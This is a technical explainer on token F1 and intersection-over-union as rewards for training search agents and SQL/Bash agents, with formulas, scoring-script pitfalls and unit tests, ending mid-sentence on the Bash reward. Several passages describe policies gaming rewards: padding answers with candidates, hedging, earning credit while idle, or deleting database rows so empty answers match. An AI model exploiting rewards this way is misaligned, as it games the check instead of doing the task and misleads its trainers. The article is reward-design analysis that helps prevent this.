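# Token-Overlap F1 and Intersection-over-Union as Rewards for Question Answering and Interactive Code Tasks

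## Answer keys, overlap scores and rewards

Token F1 and intersection-over-union (IoU) measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. Token F1 compares the words of two short texts. IoU, or the Jaccard index, compares two collections of items, such as the rows that two database queries return. Researchers first used such scores to grade finished systems. Since 2017 they have also used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

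### Two tasks

A search agent is a language model with access to a search engine. Asked which American football team represented the American Football Conference at Super Bowl 50, it may reason first and then write a query. Generation stops, the search engine returns a few passages, a program pastes them into the model's context, and the model resumes writing. It can search again if the passages aren't enough. Eventually it writes "Denver Broncos" between two markers that set off the final answer, and a program compares those words with an answer key. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models in a loop of this kind, capping the number of actions and prompting the model to rethink whenever it produced neither a query nor an answer. Harder questions need several searches in a row. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and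 colleagues, 2026) notes that the passage from one search often supplies the name needed for the next query.

In the other task, the model queries a database instead of a search engine. Asked to list all employees who joined a company after 2020, it might list the tables, look at the columns of one, and try a query in the database language SQL that fails because a column name is misspelled. It then corrects the name, sees four rows and submits. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) builds an environment for such tasks from 1,034 questions in Spider, a public dataset that pairs questions about databases with reference SQL queries. Each command counts as an action and its output as an observation. The episode ends when the model issues a submit action, and the environment then computes a reward between 0 and 1 from the latest output.

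### From a score to an update

The *policy* $\pi$ is the model being trained, which gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, given a prompt $x$. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or submission, including any searches or commands. The *gold answer* is the reference for scoring the attempt, which is "Denver Broncos" in the search example and the output of the reference query in the database example. The *reward* is the number assigned to a rollout, and training aims to raise its expected value over the training questions and the rollouts that the policy might produce for them.

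Ordinary neural-network training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the model's weights. Overlap scores do not change smoothly. A word is either in the answer or missing from it, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the text, and so the score, exactly as it was. The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) gives this as the reason why researchers brought reinforcement learning into question answering. Policy-gradient methods get round the obstacle by differentiating the log-probability of a rollout, which is smooth, and using the reward only as a multiplier. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, takes $N$ rollouts of a question and estimates the direction of the update as

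$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x),$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $y_i$, the symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, and $b$ is a baseline, typically an average reward. The difference $R_i - b$ is the *advantage*. If it is positive, the update makes the rollout more likely; if it is negative, less likely; and the larger it is in either direction, the harder the push. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, whose agent learned this way, subtracted the baseline because the raw estimate is noisy enough to make training unstable. In a search rollout some of the text comes from the search engine. The policy did not write it, so Jin and colleagues leave it out of the update.

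Because the advantage is relative to a baseline, an update can make an acceptable answer less likely. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, describe a model that samples "champion Denver Broncos" when its most likely answer, the baseline, is "Denver Broncos". The sampled answer has a token F1 of 0.8 and the baseline has 1, so the advantage is −0.2 and training discourages the sampled answer, including the part that matches the key. Their remedy was to score both answers and always reinforce the better one.

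Papers on search agents use several algorithms that differ chiefly in where the baseline comes from:

- **PPO** (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network to predict future reward and computes advantages from its predictions. It also clips each update, which keeps the policy from moving far in one step.
- **GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the second network. It samples several rollouts of the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
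- **RLOO** (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) also compares rollouts of the same question, but the baseline for each one is the mean reward of the others.

### Ways of scoring an answer

Before comparing two short texts, a scoring program normalises them by removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and usually by converting everything to lower case. Many questions have more than one gold answer. *Exact match* is 1 if the normalised answer equals any of them and 0 otherwise.

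*Containment match* is looser than exact match. It is 1 if a gold answer appears anywhere in the given answer. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call it "cover exact match" in *R1-Searcher*, which is easy to confuse with exact match.

*Precision* and *recall* look at single words. Precision is the share of the words in the given answer that also occur in the gold answer. Recall is the share of the gold answer's words that the given answer contains. An answer can buy one at the expense of the other, by being very short or very long, and token F1 is an average of the two (their harmonic mean) that is high only when both are. Against the gold answer "Denver Broncos", some possible answers come out like this:

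| Given answer | Exact match | Containment match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Denver Broncos | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| champion Denver Broncos | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Broncos | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Denver Broncos or Carolina Panthers | 0 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Carolina Panthers | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The fourth answer is a *hedged answer* because it names both teams that played without choosing between them. Containment match and recall both give it a perfect score.

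*Execution match* compares the results of two SQL queries rather than their text, because queries that look quite different can return the same rows. It is 1 if the results are the same and 0 otherwise. The default reward of Yang and colleagues is of this type, and also compares any changes that the commands made to the system. Precision and recall can be computed over rows instead of words. If the reference query returns four rows and the model finds three of them plus one that does not belong, precision and recall are both 3/4. IoU divides the shared rows by all the distinct rows in either result, which gives 3/5.

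### Why overlap scores became rewards

A reward function runs on every rollout, so the amount of computation it needs matters. An overlap score needs an answer key and a few lines of code. The main alternative in language-model training has been a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences to grade outputs. Jin and colleagues said they avoided one because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model adds computation and complexity.

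These arguments support exact match just as much as token F1. Unlike exact match, the overlap scores give *partial credit*, a reward between 0 and 1 for an attempt that is not fully correct. Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2017), in *DCN+*, argued for partial credit using a sentence that ranks the 2017 Golden State Warriors among the greatest teams in the history of the NBA. The gold answer to a question about it is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". Conventional training at the time taught a model to point at the start and end of that phrase in the text, and it gave "Warriors" no more credit than "history". Exact match also gives both answers 0. Token F1 gives "history" 0 and "Warriors" about 0.29, which is still rather low for an answer that most people would accept.

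Exact match also marks down human answers. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a dataset of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions, scored one person's answers against other people's answers to the same questions and reported 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. The mismatched answers mostly differed in inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than in substance. Yang and colleagues likewise judged exact match "usually too stringent" for database and shell tasks.

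Partial credit matters more in GRPO than the Warriors example suggests. Suppose four rollouts answer the Super Bowl question with "champion Denver Broncos", "Carolina Panthers", "Seattle Seahawks" and "New England Patriots". Exact match gives all of them 0. Every reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question, even though the first rollout named the right team. Token F1 gives rewards of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the first rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Jayadas and colleagues base their comparison of rewards on this property of GRPO. A group whose rollouts mostly share one score contributes little to the update, however many of them are wrong, and a small model that is rarely exactly right will produce many such groups.

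### A short history

Token F1 was already a standard reading-comprehension metric when Buck and colleagues used it as a reward in 2017. Their policy rewrote clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and sent the rewrites to a separate question-answering system that it could neither inspect nor change. The reward for each rewrite was the token F1 of the answer the system returned.

Later that year Xiong and colleagues applied the same reward to the answering model itself. They combined it with the conventional loss on the start and end positions, and reported that learning from F1 alone was extremely difficult because the space of possible answers was so large. Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018), in *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, kept F1 for questions with short answers. They rewarded recall in a companion task, which was to rewrite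 queries so that a search engine finds more of the relevant documents. Several measures that account for how the engine ranks the documents worked about as well as recall or slightly worse.

Yang and colleagues brought IoU into this line of work in 2023 with an SQL environment that lowers the score when the shared rows are in the wrong order. The environment returned this score as a reward, but their experiments only prompted existing models and did not train any. Their main measure, the success rate, counted only episodes with a reward of exactly 1.

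In March 2025, several groups trained search agents using different rewards. Jin and colleagues used exact match. Song and colleagues first rewarded the model only for searching in the right format, then switched to token F1 on the answer. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used token F1, with a small reward for well-formed answers that had no overlap. A few months later, *R-Search* (2025) chose F1 as a "moderately strict" reward.

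Papers from 2026 still differ in whether they reward exact match or F1. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) used exact match for its search agent, citing Jin and colleagues as the precedent. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) used token F1 but set any score below 0.3 to zero. *Agents-K1* (2026) gave F1 a weight of 0.7 in a reward for extracting facts from text. Its F1 counts matching entities and relations, so two "F1 rewards" may measure rather different things.

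### The score and what it stands for

Every score described here is a proxy for correctness. When researchers compare finished systems, they can tolerate some error in the proxy as long as it affects all the systems about equally. Such errors matter more in training, because thousands of updates move the policy towards whatever raises the score, whether or not the answers improve.

In preliminary experiments for *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a reward that they call exact match. The policy began writing very long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one, so they switched to F1. Padding a correct answer can only lose the point under the usual definition of exact match, so their reward probably behaved like containment match. A policy could also gain overlap by writing out many candidates as final answers in one rollout. *GRASP* (2026) prevents this by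 scoring only the last final answer.

Sometimes the score is accurate but leaves out something important, such as readability. Buck and colleagues' rewritten questions brought back better answers, but nothing in the reward favoured readable questions. The rewrites looked quite unlike natural paraphrases and resembled old search-engine techniques, such as giving extra weight to important terms and reducing words to their stems. Chen, Yu and Wang (2021) repeated the exercise in *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, and most of their training variants drifted towards rewrites close to the maximum length of 50 tokens. They also measured how well formed the questions were and found that training could make them worse.

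Overlap rewards can also penalize correct answers. If the gold answer is "one" and the policy writes "1", the two share no words and the reward is 0. If another rollout of the same question scores higher, the update will make the correct answer less likely.

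## Computing token F1 for a short answer

Most programs that compute token F1 derive from the official scoring script for version 1.1 of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from several documents, uses a script called *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, which is adapted from SQuAD's, according to HotpotQA's notes. The two scripts agree on almost every step. Later implementations differ from them in details that can change a score from 0 to 1.

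### The procedure

1. Extract the final answer from the rollout.
2. Normalise it and the gold answer in the same way: convert to lower case, then delete punctuation, articles and surplus spaces, in that order.
3. Split both texts into words at the spaces.
4. Count the shared words. A word that occurs twice in both texts counts twice.
5. Compute precision, recall and F1.
6. Do the same for every other gold answer and keep the highest F1.

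The SQuAD script carries out steps 2 to 6 in this order. It skips step 1 because its input file contains only the answers. A "token" here is a word set off by spaces, whereas a language model's tokens are often fragments of words.

If the answer has $m$ words, the gold answer has $n$ and they share $s$, then precision is $P = s/m$, recall is $R = s/n$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2s^2/(mn)}{s(m+n)/(mn)} = \frac{2s}{m+n}.$$

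Sun and colleagues define their reward in the short form on the right, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. This form is easier to calculate by hand. When the texts share no words, the long form divides zero by zero, so both scripts check for that case first and return 0.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of answers that F1 misjudged. For a question about a composer's date of birth, the gold answer was "2 June 1943" and the given answer was "June 3, 1943". Normalisation turns the given answer into "june 3 1943", which shares "june" and "1943" with the gold answer. F1 is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, even though the date is wrong by one day.

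### Finding the answer

Jayadas and colleagues take the answer from the last answer block in a search rollout and give a score of 0 if there is no answer block. The SQuAD script also gives 0 to a question without a prediction.

The program should search only the text that the policy wrote. The prompt that Sun and colleagues use includes an example answer, "Beijing", between the two answer markers, so a program that also searched the prompt would extract "Beijing" even when the model gave no answer. The program may also need to remove text after the answer. *BOS Summary* (2026), which scores models on the dialogue dataset QuAC, takes the text after "Answer:" and cuts off anything that runs on into the next turn of the dialogue.

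Some reward functions score the whole final response without first extracting a short answer. *Question Answering Rewards*, part of the documentation for the agent-training library AgentFly, describes one such function. In its example, the response is "Paris is the capital" and the gold answer is "Paris". Three words of the response remain after normalisation and one of them matches, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A policy trained with such a function partly learns to answer in as few words as possible.

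### Punctuation, articles and numbers

The SQuAD script deletes punctuation without inserting spaces. This correctly makes "56,000" match "56000", but it also turns "second-largest" into "secondlargest", which shares no tokens with "second largest". *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this by changing hyphens to spaces. Deleting decimal points is a worse problem because it turns "3.5" into "35", so an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten gets an F1 of 1. Exact match also gives it 1 because it uses the same normalisation.

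Wan and colleagues report an F1 of 0 for the population figure "56,000" against "56000", although deleting the comma would make the two identical. They also report an F1 of 1 for an algebra question where the gold answer was $2\mathbb{Z}$, the even integers, and the given answer was $\mathbb{Z}_2$, the integers modulo 2. Both scores would make sense if their program replaced punctuation with spaces. The comma would then split the number into "56" and "000", neither of which matches "56000". The LaTeX code for both algebraic answers would split into "2", "mathbb" and "z", and F1 ignores their order. The SQuAD script deletes punctuation, so it would correctly give the population figure a 1 and the algebra answer a 0.

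Normalisation removes only punctuation marks that are plain keyboard characters. It deletes a straight apostrophe but keeps a curly one, so "O'Brien" typed in these two ways becomes two different words. It also keeps accents, so "Beyonce" scores 0 against "Beyoncé".

Deleting articles causes errors wherever "a" is a label. The gold answer "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin", so the answer "vitamin" gets an F1 of 1 and "vitamin C" gets 0.67. The step is also specific to English. According to the documentation of micm-nlp, a language-processing library that uses this normalisation, the library's scores for other languages are not comparable to published English ones.

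### Yes, no and empty answers

HotpotQA has many questions with yes-or-no answers, and its script adds a rule for them. F1 is 0 if the two texts differ after normalisation and either one is exactly "yes", "no" or "noanswer". For example, the SQuAD script gives "yes and no" an F1 of 0.5 against the gold answer "yes", while the HotpotQA script gives it 0.

The rule also gives 0 to some correct answers. "Yes, both are American" gets 0.4 from the SQuAD script and 0 from HotpotQA's, so a policy trained on the HotpotQA version must learn to stop after the first word. The rule can also affect questions that aren't yes-or-no. If the gold answer is the band No Doubt and the policy writes only "No", it gets 0 instead of 0.67.

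Normalisation can delete an entire gold answer. If the gold answer to a multiple-choice question is "A", the SQuAD 1.1 script removes it as an article, finds no shared words and returns an F1 of 0, even if the policy also answered "A". Exact match returns 1 in that case because both normalised texts are empty. The script for SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, sets F1 to 1 if both texts are empty and to 0 if only one is, so "A" and a blank answer both get 1.

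Annotators may disagree about whether a question has an answer. QuAC's procedure, which *BOS Summary* follows, treats a question as unanswerable if at least half of its references are marked unanswerable. The model then gets credit only for abstaining. Otherwise, the scorer removes the references marked unanswerable and uses the rest.

### Repeated words

Steps 4 and 5 treat each text as a bag of words, in which order doesn't matter but repeats do. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the count of shared words as

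$$s = \sum_w \min\big(c_w(\text{answer}),\, c_w(\text{gold})\big),$$

where $c_w$ is the number of times that the word $w$ occurs. Both official scripts count in this way.

Wan and colleagues define F1 over sets, which count each distinct word once, and micm-nlp also compares sets. For most short answers, sets and bags give the same score. They give different scores for "Paris Paris Paris" when the gold answer is "Paris". With bags, only one of the answer's three words matches, so F1 is 2/4, or 0.5. With sets, the answer is reduced to "Paris", so F1 is 1 and the repetition isn't penalized. Sets can also score an incomplete answer too highly. "New York" gets 1 against "New York, New York", while the official scripts give it 0.67.

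A careless implementation might count every word in the answer that occurs anywhere in the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris Paris Paris" then has three shared words, which gives a recall of 3 and an F1 of 1.5. The policy would get a higher reward for repeating the word than for answering correctly, which scores 1.

### Words or characters

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) explicitly includes the method of splitting text in its definition of F1. Splitting on spaces works tolerably for English. In Korean, grammatical endings attach to the word before them, so a different ending makes the whole word a mismatch. *KorQuAD1.0* (2019), a Korean counterpart to SQuAD, therefore counts shared characters. One of its gold answers is "5일간" ("for 5 days"). The answer "5일" ("5 days") would score 0 by words and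 0.8 by characters.

Character F1 tends to be high in alphabetic languages because unrelated words share many letters. "Carolina Panthers" and "Denver Broncos" share no words but have eight letters in common, so the wrong team gets a character F1 of about 0.55. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which tests models in several languages, splits Chinese and Japanese into characters and other languages into words, so its F1 scores for those two languages are not comparable with the rest. A reward that mixed the two methods would likewise not be comparable across training questions.

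### One gold answer or several

Crowdworkers supplied at least two additional answers for every question in the development and test sets of *SQuAD*, and the script takes the best F1 over all the answers to a question. The training questions have only the original answer. F1 is therefore stricter as a reward for training a policy on those questions than as a score for testing it.

The HotpotQA script compares a prediction with a single gold answer. PyTerrier, a library for search experiments, copies HotpotQA's F1 function and takes the maximum score over multiple gold answers. AgentFly's function accepts one gold answer as a string, so anyone with a list needs to score each answer separately and keep the highest score. Joining the list into one string would lower a correct answer's score, because the answer would match only a fraction of the gold words.

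### Worked cases

The table applies the SQuAD script to five answers, each with a single gold answer.

| Gold answer | Given answer | Shared words | All words | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Michelle Obama | 1 | 2 + 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Barack Obama | Barack Hussein Obama II | 2 | 2 + 4 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Barack Obama | the 44th president | 0 | 2 + 2 | 0 | Yes |
| not guilty | guilty | 1 | 2 + 1 | 0.67 | No, the opposite |
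| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 2 | 3 + 3 | 0.67 | No |

A correct full name, a reversed verdict and a wrong date all get a token F1 of 0.67, so no cut-off on the score can separate the correct answer from the two wrong ones.

Because step 6 keeps the highest score, adding a gold answer can raise an answer's score but never lower it. A longer gold list can therefore help only with answers that score too low. "The 44th president" gets 0 because it is missing from the list, and adding it would raise its score to 1. Adding "Barack Hussein Obama II" would also raise that answer's score to 1. A longer list would also fix mismatches between digits and number words. In *Quasar* (2017), for example, human testers lost credit for answering "0" because the gold answer was "zero". Wan and colleagues found a similar mismatch between "Autocrat" and "one person".

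It's hard to think of every acceptable wording in advance, and each one added to the list of reference answers gives partial credit to more wrong answers. For example, adding "the 44th president" raises the F1 of "the 43rd president" from 0 to 0.5.

The errors in the other direction come from the formula. "Michelle Obama", "guilty" and "June 3, 1943" score too high because F1 gives every word the same weight. "Not" counts as much as "guilty", and the day counts as much as the year. If the answer and the gold answer both have $n$ words and differ in one of them, F1 is $(n-1)/n$. That is 0 for one word, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten, whether the wrong word is trivial or changes the meaning. The date format also matters. "1943-06-03" normalises to a single word, so it scores 0 against "1943-06-02", while the same dates written out would score 0.67.

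Occasionally the gold answer is wrong. Three expert raters re-scored 50 items from *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, and three of the gold answers were flagged as incorrect or contestable. A wrong gold answer penalizes a correct response under both exact match and F1.

### Unit tests

AgentFly has a second F1 reward that, according to its documentation, requires at least one tool call. The code requires two, because it treats the last tool call as the one that delivers the answer. The usage example on the same documentation page contains only one tool message, so its correct answer, "Paris", would get a reward of 0.

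The tests below use the SQuAD 1.1 rules unless they name another script.

- Gold "Denver Broncos", answer "The Denver Broncos!": F1 is 1.
- Gold "56000", answer "56,000": F1 is 1. A result of 0 suggests that the program replaces punctuation with spaces.
- Gold "2 June 1943", answer "June 2, 1943": F1 is 1, since order doesn't matter.
- Gold "Paris", answer "Paris Paris Paris": F1 is 0.5. A result of 1 points to sets, and 1.5 to the counting error described above.
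- Gold list "zero" and "0", answer "0": F1 is 1, whichever comes first in the list.
- Gold "Denver Broncos", blank answer: F1 is 0, with no division error.
- Gold "yes", answer "Yes, both are American": F1 is 0.4, or 0 under the HotpotQA rule.
- Gold "A", answer "A": F1 is 0, or 1 under the SQuAD 2.0 script.
- Gold "Beijing", a prompt that contains "Beijing" as its example, and a rollout with no answer: the reward is 0 before any format floor.
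- A rollout with a correct answer block followed by a wrong one: the reward depends only on the last block.

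## Computing intersection-over-union for database queries and shell commands

A database query returns rows, and a shell command may change files as well as print text, so scoring these tasks requires comparing more than words. In InterCode, Yang and colleagues score SQL results by the IoU of their rows, adjusted for order. Their reward for Bash, the standard command language of Linux, adds up three comparisons, and an agent that does nothing can get about two thirds of the full reward.

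### The InterCode environments

Each task runs in a Docker container, a sandbox that protects the rest of the machine from destructive commands. The SQL environment has the 1,034 Spider questions and a MySQL server with the 20 databases they refer to. The Bash environment has 200 tasks that Yang and colleagues took from NL2Bash, a dataset that pairs English instructions with shell commands. They built file systems for these tasks and edited vague instructions to name specific files in them. A Python environment has 117 programming problems. Its reward is the share of unit tests that the submitted function passes, so it needs no overlap score.

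Because the SQL reward depends only on the latest output, an agent can lose credit by checking its work. Suppose it finds the right four employees, then lists the columns of another table to make sure it hasn't missed anything, and submits. The latest output is now a list of columns, which shares no rows with the gold output, so the reward is 0.

An illustration in the InterCode paper shows an SQL result with a reward of 3/7, which counts as a failure in the success rate. In *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also measured success rates when they tested a planning method on InterCode.

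In the setting that Yang and colleagues call Try Again, the environment scored the output of every command and ended the episode once the reward reached 1, or after ten turns. GPT-4 solved 73.7% of the SQL tasks this way, compared with 9.1% with a single attempt. Much of the gain from interaction seems to come from exploring the database, because the prompt didn't give table or column names. When the researchers added those names, GPT-3.5's success rate with a single attempt rose from 10.5% to 67.9%, and Try Again raised it only to 72.8%.

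With Try Again, the model also doesn't have to decide when to stop, and no later command can overwrite a correct output. With ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning and commands, GPT-3.5 had to decide when to stop. It succeeded more often on SQL than with Try Again (58.7% against 47.3%) but much less often on Bash (20.5% against 46.5%). Overwritten outputs may explain part of the drop on Bash, although the two settings also used different prompts.

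### Scoring the rows

Call the agent's rows $A$ and the gold rows $G$. The SQL reward takes five steps:

1. Take the agent's latest output. If it isn't a list of rows, for example because the database returned an error message, the reward is 0.
2. Count the rows that $A$ and $G$ share. Two rows match only if they contain the same values in the same columns.
3. Divide by the number of rows in the union of $A$ and $G$. The result is the IoU.
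4. Compare the order of the shared rows in the two lists, using a statistic called Kendall's tau ($\tau$).
5. Multiply the IoU by an order factor between 0 and 1.

As a formula, this is

$$R = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|} \cdot \frac{\tau + 1}{2}.$$

Query results often contain identical rows. Yang and colleagues say that their IoU accounts for duplicates, though their formula doesn't show how. The usual rule is to count each distinct row in both lists, then add the smaller count to the intersection and the larger count to the union. Suppose a question asks for the country of every singer, and the gold rows are France, France and Japan. If the agent's query includes the keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicates, it returns only France and Japan. The intersection has two rows and the union three, so the IoU is 2/3. If both lists were converted to sets, the IoU would be 1. It would also be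 1 for a faulty join that returns every gold row twice, compared with 1/2 under the usual rule.

### The order factor

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of shared rows. If the same row comes first in both lists, the pair is concordant; if not, it is discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

which runs from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for lists in the same order. The reward needs a number between 0 and 1, so it uses $(\tau + 1)/2$. This simplifies to $C/(C+D)$, the share of pairs that are in the right order.

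For example, let the gold rows be a, b, c, d and the agent's rows be b, a, c, e. The lists share three rows (a, b and c) and contain five distinct rows in total, so the IoU is 3/5. The shared rows form three pairs. The agent reverses a and b but puts the other two pairs in the right order, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The order factor is then 2/3, and the reward is 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.4.

Other results for the same gold rows give these rewards:

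| Agent's rows | IoU | Pairs in the right order | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 4/4 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 3/4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| b, a, c, e | 3/5 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 |
| a, b | 2/4 | 1 of 1 | 0.5 |
| b, a | 2/4 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| d, c, b, a | 4/4 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

An agent that returns all four rows in reverse order gets a reward of 0, while an agent that returns only two of them in the right order gets 0.5. This is hard to justify even when the question asks for a sorted list, since the first agent probably needs to change only one keyword in its query.

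The order factor is even harder to justify when the question doesn't ask for any order. SQL guarantees the order of rows only if the query has an ORDER BY clause. Without one, two correct queries can return the same rows in different orders, for instance if they join the tables differently. If the order were random, a complete result would earn 0.5 on average, and a complete result of four rows would earn the full 1 only once in 24 times. Databases usually order rows more regularly than that, but the reward still depends on an order the question didn't specify. A safer rule is to apply the order factor only if the gold query sorts its final result. Even then, some rows can tie, such as two employees with the same salary, and either query may list them in either order.

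### Pitfalls in computing tau

The Python library SciPy has a Kendall's tau function that takes two arrays of rankings. The printed InterCode formula applies tau to the two lists of shared rows. A program that passes those rows directly to such a function, without first converting them to ranks, can get the wrong answer. Suppose the gold rows are the numbers 30, 10, 20 and the agent returns them in reverse, as 20, 10, 30. The function pairs 30 with 20, 10 with 10 and 20 with 30, then checks whether larger numbers go with larger numbers. They do in two of the three comparisons, so tau comes out as 1/3 and the order factor as 2/3. A program can get the correct values, −1 and 0, by replacing each of the agent's rows with its position in the gold list, which gives 3, 2, 1, and comparing those positions with 1, 2, 3.

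Duplicate rows complicate the conversion. If the gold rows are a, a, b, a simple lookup finds the first "a" both times and gives a perfect answer the positions 1, 1, 3 instead of 1, 2, 3. SciPy's default variant, tau-b, adjusts for the tie and gives about 0.82 instead of 1. The perfect answer would then get a reward of about 0.91 and count as a failure. Numbering the copies avoids this problem because the agent's first "a" then matches the first "a" in the gold list, and its second matches the second.

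Tau needs at least two shared rows. With only one, there are no pairs, and the printed formula divides zero by zero. The released code must handle at least some of these cases. Yang and colleagues tested their environments by submitting gold commands as if an agent had written them and checking that the reward was 1. Many Spider questions have a single-row answer, so these tests would have failed if the code left tau undefined there. The same argument applies to gold queries that return no rows, for which the IoU itself is zero divided by zero.

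The tests don't cover an agent that finds only one of four gold rows. The reward is 0.25 if the program sets the order factor to 1, but 0.125 if it sets tau to 0. Setting the factor to 1 makes more sense because a single row cannot be out of order. The program should also return 0 when there are no shared rows. Otherwise it may multiply an IoU of 0 by an undefined tau, which makes the reward undefined in standard computer arithmetic. In GRPO, one undefined reward would make the group mean undefined, and therefore the advantage of every rollout in the group.

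### When rows are a poor unit of credit

IoU gives partial credit for matching rows, not for a nearly correct query. Suppose a question asks for the employees in one department, the correct answer has five rows, and the agent forgets the filter. If the company has 100 employees, the IoU is 5/100, or 0.05, even before the order factor. If it has six, the same mistake gives 5/6, or 0.83, so the score depends on the size of the table. IoU can also favour the worse mistake. In the company with 100 employees, suppose another agent filters by the right department but adds a needless condition and returns only one of the five rows. Its IoU is 0.2, four times that of the agent that forgot the filter.

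Questions that begin with "How many" usually need a COUNT query, which returns one row with one number. If the right number is 42, the answers 41 and 4,000 both get an IoU of 0, the same reward as an error message. Queries for averages, sums and maxima also return a single number, so for all these questions IoU is identical to execution match and gives no partial credit.

A result can also contain all the right values and still score 0. If the gold output includes (29, "Ross") and the agent returns ("Ross", 29), the rows don't match. Yang and colleagues chose this rule because column order matters in many SQL questions. The rule is less clearly right for a question such as "What are the names and ages of the singers?", where a reader would accept either order. An extra column also reduces the reward to 0, even if the rows are otherwise correct. Scores that count matching cells or columns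 are more lenient.

Wrong queries sometimes get full marks. If a question asks for employees who joined after 2020, a query for those who joined in 2020 or later returns the same rows whenever nobody joined in 2020. A query that filters on a misspelled department name returns nothing, which is a perfect match if the gold query also returns nothing. Execution match is equally affected, since both scores depend only on the output from one set of data.

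Another risk in training is that a policy can change the data. The SQL environment doesn't restore the databases between episodes because none of the gold queries modifies them, but Yang and colleagues' test account has full privileges on all the tables. If a policy used that account to delete every row of a table, the rows would still be missing in later episodes. If the environment also ran the gold query after the deletion, a simple gold query on that table would return nothing, and an agent that returned nothing would match it. A read-only account prevents this.

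### The Bash reward

Some Bash tasks ask for information, such as the number of files in a folder. Others ask for a change, such as moving a folder or adding a line to a file. The reward therefore compares both the latest output and the changes to the file system:

$$R = 0.34\,\mathrm{sim}(A_{\text{out}}, G_{\text{out}}) + 0.33\,\big(1 - \mathrm{erf}(m)\big) + 0.33\,\frac{c}{s}.$$

The *output term* measures the similarity between the agent's printed text and the gold command's. It represents each text as a vector of TF-IDF word weights, which are higher for words that occur often in that text and lower for words that occur in many texts. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if the texts have no words in common.

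For the *change term*, the environment lists every path that the agent added, changed or deleted, and makes the same list for the gold command. The number $m$ counts the entries that appear in only one of the lists, so it includes both missing and unnecessary changes. The Gauss error function, erf, rises from 0 toward 1 so quickly as $m$ grows that the change term is close to all-or-nothing. The term is worth 0.33 when $m = 0$, 0.05 when $m = 1$, and less than 0.002 when $m = 2$.

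The *content term* is $c/s$, where $s$ is the number of entries that appear in both lists and $c$ is the number of those entries whose file contents are correct. The environment checks the contents by comparing a short fingerprint (an MD5 hash) of each file. If $s$ is 0, $c/s$ is set to 1.

Yang and colleagues describe the three weights as arbitrary. They also say that the full reward requires an exact output match, but the similarity measure alone doesn't ensure this because it ignores word order. If the task is to list files from largest to smallest, an alphabetical list of the same files has a similarity of 1. The SQL reward, by contrast, lowers the score for differences in order even when order is irrelevant.

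Short outputs cause another problem. Suppose the gold command prints "42 notes.txt" and the agent's prints "41 notes.txt". If the program computes the weights from these two outputs alone, their similarity is about 0.5, because they share the file name. The wrong count then gets a total reward of about 0.83. If the outputs are "7" and "8", there may be nothing to compare. Yang and colleagues compute the weights with the machine-learning library scikit-learn, whose default settings discard single-character words and stop with an error if no words remain. The surrounding code has to catch the error and compare the two outputs directly.

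### What an idle agent earns

Consider a task that asks how many text files a folder contains. The gold command changes no files. An agent that changes nothing and prints something irrelevant gets 0 for the output term. Both lists of changes are empty, so $m = 0$ and $\mathrm{erf}(0) = 0$, which gives the agent the full 0.33 for the change term. There are no shared changes either, so the content term is also 0.33 by default. The total is

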